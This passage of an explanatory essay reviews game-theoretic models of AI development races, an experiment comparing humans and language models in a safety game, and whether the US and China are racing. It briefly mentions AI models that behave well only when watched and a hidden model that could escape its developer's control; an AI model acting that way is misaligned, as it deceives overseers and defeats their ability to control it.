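The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both sides had just chosen Safe, and the statistical significance of this result depended on whether the analysis included the player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead.

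The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government deciding whether to risk a disaster that would hurt its own citizens might behave differently.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared these participants with seven language models playing the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

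OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but it did not play like a person. When Pham and colleagues measured how much different facts helped predict the next choice, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns, and human players showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

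Telling a model that it represented a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played. If companies or governments let AI agents make such decisions, how safely the agents act could depend heavily on who writes their instructions.

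It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q could change its choices, even in the same game. The full test covered only this model, which was not one of the seven, so the others may understand the game better. Until someone tests whether they do, simulated races between language models are poor evidence about how people or states would behave.

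### Does safety really cost speed?

All these models leave out a great deal. Armstrong's model has one finish line, fixed capabilities and no way for teams to negotiate, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In other models, the danger builds up over time as every rival adds to it. The assumption that matters most for policy is that safety slows a developer down. If it doesn't, competition gives developers no reason to cut safety.

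Some safety work may well speed a developer up. A commenter quoted on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected to Armstrong's model because teams need at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful. An unreliable product may also find few buyers.

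Han and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model. If people discover that developers have been acting unsafely, or lose trust in AI, the race might take longer, so cutting corners could also slow development.

Suppose Armstrong's model is changed so that safety slows a team down only above 0.3, because customers demand that much anyway. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can now choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2, because the follower gains nothing by dropping below 0.3. In this example, commercial pressure cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent, but above the level customers demand, teams still trade safety for speed.

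Customers will probably pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would be other people. They may also be unable to tell a safe model from one that behaves well only when watched. When a laboratory uses its best model for AI research before releasing it, the model has no outside customers who could complain.

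Some precautions take time, however useful they are. A laboratory that holds back a finished model for three months of testing gives its rivals that time to catch up. It can avoid the delay if the tests can be done during development. Safety work that makes products more useful also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and could speed up the race. The assumption that safety slows developers down therefore applies least to work on everyday reliability and most to delaying or cancelling a powerful model because of a danger that customers can't see.

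## Models in which all rivals share the catastrophe

A developer that delays a powerful model because of its dangers can watch its rivals and speed up again if they don't slow down too. Armstrong's model leaves this out because each team chooses its safety level only once. Newer models let rivals adjust their speed over time, or let any of them cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Some of these models suggest that self-interest can hold rivals back, but in one of them the size of the disaster makes no difference.

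### Racing ahead of safety research

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed rate g, which is less than full speed.

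There is no risk while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard rate λ is the chance per year of this disaster, given that it has not happened yet. λ can rise as the leading company gets further above the threshold, but the arithmetic is simplest if λ is constant.

Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. If its capability is A and its rival's is B, its annual profit is e^(αA − βB), with α larger than β. When both race at full speed, profits therefore grow at the rate α − β. When both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no risk. If both start on the threshold with an annual profit of 1, and r is the discount rate, the two courses are worth

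pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and r = 0.1. Pacing is then worth 1/0.08, or 12.5 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current profit if the annual hazard is 0.01 and 11.1 times if it is 0.03. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.02, or about a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, because racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.02 to annual profit growth. Below that hazard, the companies prefer racing. They count only their own lost profits, and would prefer pacing at a lower hazard if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

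### Why racing can continue when both would rather pace

Above 0.02 both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, which depend on α as well as on α − β. The last column continues the example with α = 0.08 and β = 0.04:

| Hazard | Possible equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.02 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.02 to 0.04 |
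| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 0.04 |

To see why both are possible in the middle, take a hazard of 0.03 and suppose that each company picks a course and never changes it. The formulas give these values for one company:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Company races | 14.3 | 11.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and pacing becomes possible only because the companies can respond to each other. A company that sped up while its rival kept pacing would get 14.3. If the rival would notice and immediately start racing too, the company would get 11.1, less than the 12.5 from pacing.

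But if the rival is going to race, slowing down doesn't make the company safer, because the rival's model will be above the threshold either way. The company loses ground and ends up with 7.7. Each company may therefore race because it expects the other to.

A company that is ahead has more influence, since its own model determines the risk until the rival catches up. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard for a while. If the hazard is above 0.04, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

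The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens as each side's progress hurts the other more. Two hostile rivals could therefore stay stuck in a race at a level of risk that would make friendlier rivals slow down.

Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both limits, so pacing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost at full speed.

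Pacing can also come too late. If companies pause above the threshold, their existing models stay risky until safety research catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.03, two equally capable companies would wait up to about 2.6 years. If they had already raced for longer than that, they would keep racing because the wait would not be worth it.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. A company could promise to pace itself but secretly speed up, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see it. By the time a rival discovers the cheating and starts racing, the cheater has a lead it can keep.

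With the same numbers as before, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | 8 months |
| 0.025 | 3.5 years |
| 0.03 | 8.2 years |

Secrecy is most harmful just above the 0.02 limit, where the companies gain little from pacing and a short head start is enough to tempt them to race. Below that limit they would race even without secrecy, and above 0.04 pacing can last no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follow their internal work.

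They also assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor risk until it is released. But it could help its developer do research, or escape control, before outsiders knew it existed, so secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than these lags suggest.

An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is harsher because a company that stops can never start again. When monitoring is very noisy, each company learns of the other's stop too late to stop in time itself. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. The outcome also depends heavily on how much each company trusts the other to be rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with a lot of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

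Armstrong found that ignorance makes a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's results differ because a company in their models can respond when its rival speeds up, which gives the rival less reason to do so. Public measurements should therefore help more in a long contest than in a final sprint.

### Why three labs race so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Having a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A catastrophe at any laboratory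 destroys the future value of all three.

Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, at the level that is best for the three laboratories together. He also removes the causes of racing one at a time:

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the risk it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
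| No advantage from finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for how research shares affect arrival dates. The common rule nearly stops research at first. But the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of a laboratory's compute is more than all it had at the start. A milder rule that allows at most 12 months of delay would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

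Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer another month of delay must make things before a laboratory accepts it. He measures safety by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory demands a much larger reduction:

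Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percent

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The laboratory demands 0.75 percent instead of 0.25 because it bears only a third of the losses from the risk it creates. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, since every month of delay improves its rivals' chances of winning.

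The contest's share of the improvement that the common rule brings depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement. If the laboratories first take account of all the risk they create, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent.

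The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A laboratory that bears only a third of the losses needs only a third as much private benefit to justify the same risk, so it is much more willing to take that risk to win.

### One lab's restraint and full publication

A single laboratory can do little by slowing down alone. If one adopts the 0.06 percent share of the common rule, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of this drop comes from the restrained laboratory creating much less danger, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had not slowed at all.

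Even this modest response from rivals isn't guaranteed. Gan finds that if the prize is small compared with what the losers keep, slight restraint by one laboratory makes the others speed up. A joint promise to slow down would also fail, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

More safety work reduces the danger but doesn't stop the race. If every laboratory uses 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the common rule also applies. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which lets each company set its own speed, will not slow the race.

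Full publication works much better in the model. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all would advance together, and none could gain a lead by working harder. Each would also bear the danger of its research in the same proportion as it enjoyed the benefit of finishing sooner. The laboratories would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

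This result is surprising because publication usually helps followers catch up and speeds up the whole field. It depends on every laboratory publishing all its findings promptly, since one that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime, which restores part of the contest. The paper also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that someone uses published findings to do harm. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, which is a serious problem if the aim is to slow a race between states.

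### How much depends on the inputs

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios. He also assumes that racing laboratories use 50 percent of their compute for capability research, then adjusts the contest until it produces that share. If discounting and shared risk can't explain the 50 percent by themselves, the contest will necessarily look important.

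The results change considerably with the inputs:

- **A 25 percent chance of catastrophe when racing.** The common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the improvement on average instead of 65.
- **A takeoff period of 36 months.** The common rule extends it to 84 months and leaves a catastrophe risk of about 4 percent.
- **A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months.** No strength of contest makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. If the contest stays as strong as before, the laboratories race as fast as the model allows.
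- **A racing risk below about 12 percent.** The laboratories would spend more than 50 percent on research even without a contest.

That last case could matter in practice, because surveys of AI researchers usually give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure for his model should be higher, because the model assumes a very rapid takeoff has already begun. But if the survey estimates also hold during such a takeoff, his explanation of the race would be wrong, since companies would hurry even without a prize for finishing first.

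Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, also assumes that safety research continues to progress when capability research slows or stops. Supporters of fast development dispute this. If safety knowledge stopped growing during a pause, delay would have no benefit in either model, and in Gan's it would add danger because people would live with risky systems for longer.

### Can a larger disaster deter a state?

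The bleakest model of a race between states comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. Two states are close to AGI, and whichever deploys it first takes everything. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of building it, D the cost of a disaster to each state and p the chance that the AGI is safe. The two states then get

leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

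follower: −(1 − p)D

Since the disaster harms both equally, it doesn't affect which position is better. A state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

Suppose p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 500. A state prefers to lead if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so both rush to deploy. Doubling D, the harm from the disaster, doesn't stop the race but widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

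Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can hope to avoid a nuclear war, so attacking becomes less attractive the more destructive a war would be. Waiting to deploy AGI doesn't protect a state in this way if its rival deploys dangerous AGI anyway.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its AGI would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with 70 percent, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 0.1 × 500 = 50. That is more than the cost of building AGI, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. The people most worried about a disaster could therefore race hardest.

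These results assume that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the state waits. In the example where AGI is worth 100, waiting brings an expected loss of 100q and deploying brings a loss of 30, so waiting is better if q is below 30 percent. If the disaster were ten times as bad, waiting would be better for any q below 93 percent. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will hold back.

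Tan's model is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race that nobody expects to stop. He makes a similar distinction when he contrasts it with a RAND model of states deciding whether to start racing. In that model, a severe enough disaster can make restraint stable. He also thinks good monitoring could calm the earlier stages but cause a sprint at the end, when the state that is behind sees it is about to lose.

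His main remedy is to share the prize, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues added to Armstrong's model. With the numbers above, the leader would wait as long as is best for both states together only if the follower received about 48 percent of the benefits. As with the windfall clause, the winner might not keep its promise to share.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in their May 2026 preprint. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own work but is less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, and the catastrophe is a loss of C, which may be much more than 1.

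For two equally capable states, the formulas in their appendix give these results:

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable | Racing or pausing is stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the winner's gain, little uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

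In the middle range, each state wants to pause if the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. This resembles the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, but here the range depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence favours pausing because racing is then less likely to change who wins.

A state that is well ahead might pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses. The follower therefore races, and the leader still prefers to pause. This counts against the idea that a large American lead would be enough to make a pause safe.

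Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan mainly because a state in their model can pause and still win. Two equally capable states that both pause each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance if there is little uncertainty. Pausing in this sense sounds more like slow, careful development than a moratorium. If a paused state had no chance against a racing one, it would face the same risk of catastrophe whatever it did. The harm from a catastrophe would then not affect its choice, as in Tan's model, and no state would pause alone.

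A mutual halt could still last. Suppose it leaves both states where they are, which we value at 0, and a state that raced alone would certainly win. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each state would hold back if it thought a catastrophe was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Human extinction would surely be that bad, but leaders would have to believe that the 15 percent risk was real.

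Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But researchers and voters don't decide whether a country races. Most of this evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

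### What carries over from firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for companies, but they say its results might apply to the United States and China. Some of the model's assumptions fit states at least as well as companies. Uncontrolled superintelligence could harm every country, whoever built it, and a race with two main competitors describes the two countries better than it describes the AI industry.

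A company can lose only its future profits, while a government may also care about its citizens' lives, which should make it more cautious. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, governments' fear of domination would raise β, which would widen the range of risks at which the two rivals could be stuck in a race.

States can also keep secrets more easily than companies. A company has to release a model to earn money from it, and the release eventually shows rivals what the model can do, whereas an army can use a model for years without telling anyone. The delay before discovery, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as fixed, might therefore have no clear limit.

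States also don't act as single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, and that many groups inside a country pursue their own aims. A government could impose Gan's common rule on its own laboratories, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to agree to it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends its model to two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This makes a short pause safer than the six-month lead suggests.

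But in one calculation where the other country keeps racing, a domestic limit on monthly risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The limit slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability.

An agreement between the two countries can also become harder to keep over time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster than it could at the start. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at first but less than six after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, and both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, but the AI Futures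 Project proposes a five-year pause for the United States and China.

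## Whether the United States and China are in a race

An agreement to slow down should be easier to reach if the United States and China are not both trying to build superintelligence first. People who say the two countries are in a race may mean that they compete in AI, that they have the same goal, or that being first will decide the outcome. Hardly anyone denies that they compete, since they openly fight over chips, customers and military technology. But they could compete hard and still have different goals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that people usually debate the race itself without examining the assumptions behind it.

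Officials in Washington disagree about what winning would mean. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration is divided. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that the world ran on American technology instead of China's. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A contest for customers has no natural end, and both countries could do well in it.

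The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. They say a country could only win for good by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation, and few people who talk about "winning the race" admit to wanting that. They also think rivals catch up too quickly for a lead to be decisive. For example, Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

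They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and EUV machines, because these depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. The American lead in compute depends partly on EUV machines, so it should shrink much more slowly than the lead in models. Their argument is also weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself. They expect diminishing returns to prevent a runaway lead, but they argue mainly that racing to build superintelligence would be reckless, which leaves open whether it would be decisive.

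### Arms races and the security dilemma

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in 1958 as a competitive peacetime build-up of arms by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. Colin Gray added in 1971 that the rivals must see each other as adversaries and design their forces with each other in mind. Two countries that expanded their armies to deal with unrelated neighbours would therefore not be in an arms race with each other.

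Military AI fits these definitions fairly well. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". But according to Transformer, the Pentagon requested only about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, a tiny fraction of what the big American cloud companies are investing. That figure may leave out secret programmes, and an army can also use commercial models. Still, most AI investment comes from companies that want customers and fear each other at least as much as they fear China.

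The two governments also don't behave as they would in a nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is far less secret than nuclear weapons research was, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. But there are also signs of a shift toward arms-race behaviour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

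Countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so it arms as well. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as is the case with tanks, which can be used for both, but not with fortresses.

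AI is more like the tank. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and the data centre that runs it may look like any other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Nobody knows yet whether AI will make attacking easier than defending overall, so it is hard to say how severe the dilemma will become.

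Export controls can also create a security dilemma, even when no weapons are involved. American officials may see a ban on chip sales as keeping dangerous technology from a rival's army, while Chinese officials may see it as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The two countries can therefore be in a security dilemma over AI even though they are not clearly racing to build the same system.

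### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States built up its nuclear forces partly because it believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles ready about a year after deploying their first, and 500 one or two years after that, and some Air Force estimates were higher. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

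Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes, but he wouldn't reveal the flights to prove his point. Spy satellites began returning pictures in August 1960. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower still, and the United States was ahead.

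The build-up went on anyway. Kennedy had accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after taking office, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. That year Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He still defended the original decision, because the Soviet Union could have built a much larger force and the United States had to plan for that.

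The Soviet Union then did build a large missile force. It put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness in long-range missiles, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. It had other reasons for the build-up, including the humiliation of having to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. But a false estimate had helped to produce an American force that gave Soviet leaders a reason to catch up.

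The comparison with AI is useful but limited. American intelligence got a number wrong in the 1950s, and photographs could correct it. Estimates of China's AI capabilities are uncertain by months, but there is little doubt that its models are close behind. The main uncertainty is about what Chinese leaders want, which can't be determined from photographs.

### What China is aiming for

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning the White House that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". But a country can want the world's leading AI industry without wanting to build superintelligence.

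Official plans since then have concentrated on using AI in the economy. According to Transformer, the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", also suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

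The fullest case that China isn't racing is *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argue that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they may not want it in the form American companies describe. The article also cites China's plans for an AI safety oversight system and its calls for international cooperation, though such calls are easy for a government to make.

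Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The four largest Chinese technology companies are investing $102 billion in 2026, which is enough for a serious attempt, even though their American counterparts are spending far more. Transformer plays down these ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but this makes China look weaker than it is, because Zhipu is one of its smaller AI companies.

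Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, think that truly general AI must have a body and act in the physical world. If many Chinese leaders share this view, China might invest heavily in robots without racing towards what American laboratories call AGI.

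State spending is harder to interpret. In early 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced that it would provide 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to the AI industry over five years. This looks like ordinary industrial policy, since most of the money is financing for companies throughout the supply chain. A state project to build AGI would more likely gather chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to do that.

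In September 2026 Beijing rejected calls to slow down AI development. The refusal shows that China won't easily agree to a slowdown, but it is weak evidence about whether China wants superintelligence. A country that mainly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals would probably refuse, just as a country in a race would. China is also behind, so it could see a slowdown as an American attempt to preserve a lead.

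### Is China racing quietly, or about to start?

People who distrust the official plans reply that a government pursuing a decisive weapon would not announce it. In 2024 the congressional commission that called for an American AGI project treated China as a competitor in the race to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely calls the commission's evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete.

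A very large secret project would also be hard to run with so few chips. One as big as Colossus 2, the largest American site, would take roughly a quarter of the compute available to China, including what its companies rent abroad. Chinese companies are already short of chips and would notice losing a quarter of their compute. A smaller project that developed better methods, or stole them, would be much easier to hide.

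It is more plausible that China will start racing later. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI", and DeepSeek's success the following year brought AI companies more attention from China's leaders. Xi Jinping has also invoked the "two bombs, one satellite" campaign, which gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, as a model for technological effort in general, though not for AGI in particular. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

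That seems to be the best reading of the public evidence, but China's plans could change. Chinese companies trying to build better coding agents need many of the same methods, chips and engineers that a superintelligence project would. If the Chinese government decided to pursue superintelligence, it could start from laboratories that are only months behind the American ones. American officials therefore can't infer from China's current plans that it would stay far behind for long.

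### Who promotes the race story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of this story. He says the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous because companies use it to justify progress at any cost, and because it could eventually make China race.

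In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies and investors have used the race story. One of them, Yi-Ling Liu, presents much of its material in Transformer. Their method is historical: they trace who told the story, what policy each speaker wanted and how those speakers were connected to the government. The sources include congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, industry papers and records of contracts and political donations. Liu gives these examples:

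- **Sam Altman, 2017.** The head of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- **Mark Zuckerberg, 2018.** Testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, the head of Facebook warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China.
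- **Alexandr Wang, 2025.** The day after President Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence contract, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post saying that America "must win the AI war".
- **OpenAI, 2025.** In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy it asked for, including looser copyright rules for training data.

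Liu concludes that companies have used the race story to support export controls, military contracts and weaker regulation. But companies disagree about which policies it supports. Anthropic cites China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling chips. This suggests that the story is persuasive enough for companies to use it for opposite policies. It is also a reason to doubt that a single industry campaign created it.

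The study can show who benefited from the story and repeated it, but not how much it changed official decisions. Companies may use it because officials already believe it. Liu finds links between those officials and the industry (several Trump appointees had worked for technology investors), but these links don't show that any official changed their mind. Transformer is not neutral either. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funded some of the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

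Other studies of political language find that the idea extends well beyond companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identified "AI nationalism" as one of the shared assumptions, meaning the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Its examples include Democratic senators as well as Altman. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of texts by AI executives, finds that the executives' language both shapes the political climate and responds to it.

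### The reply that the rivalry is real

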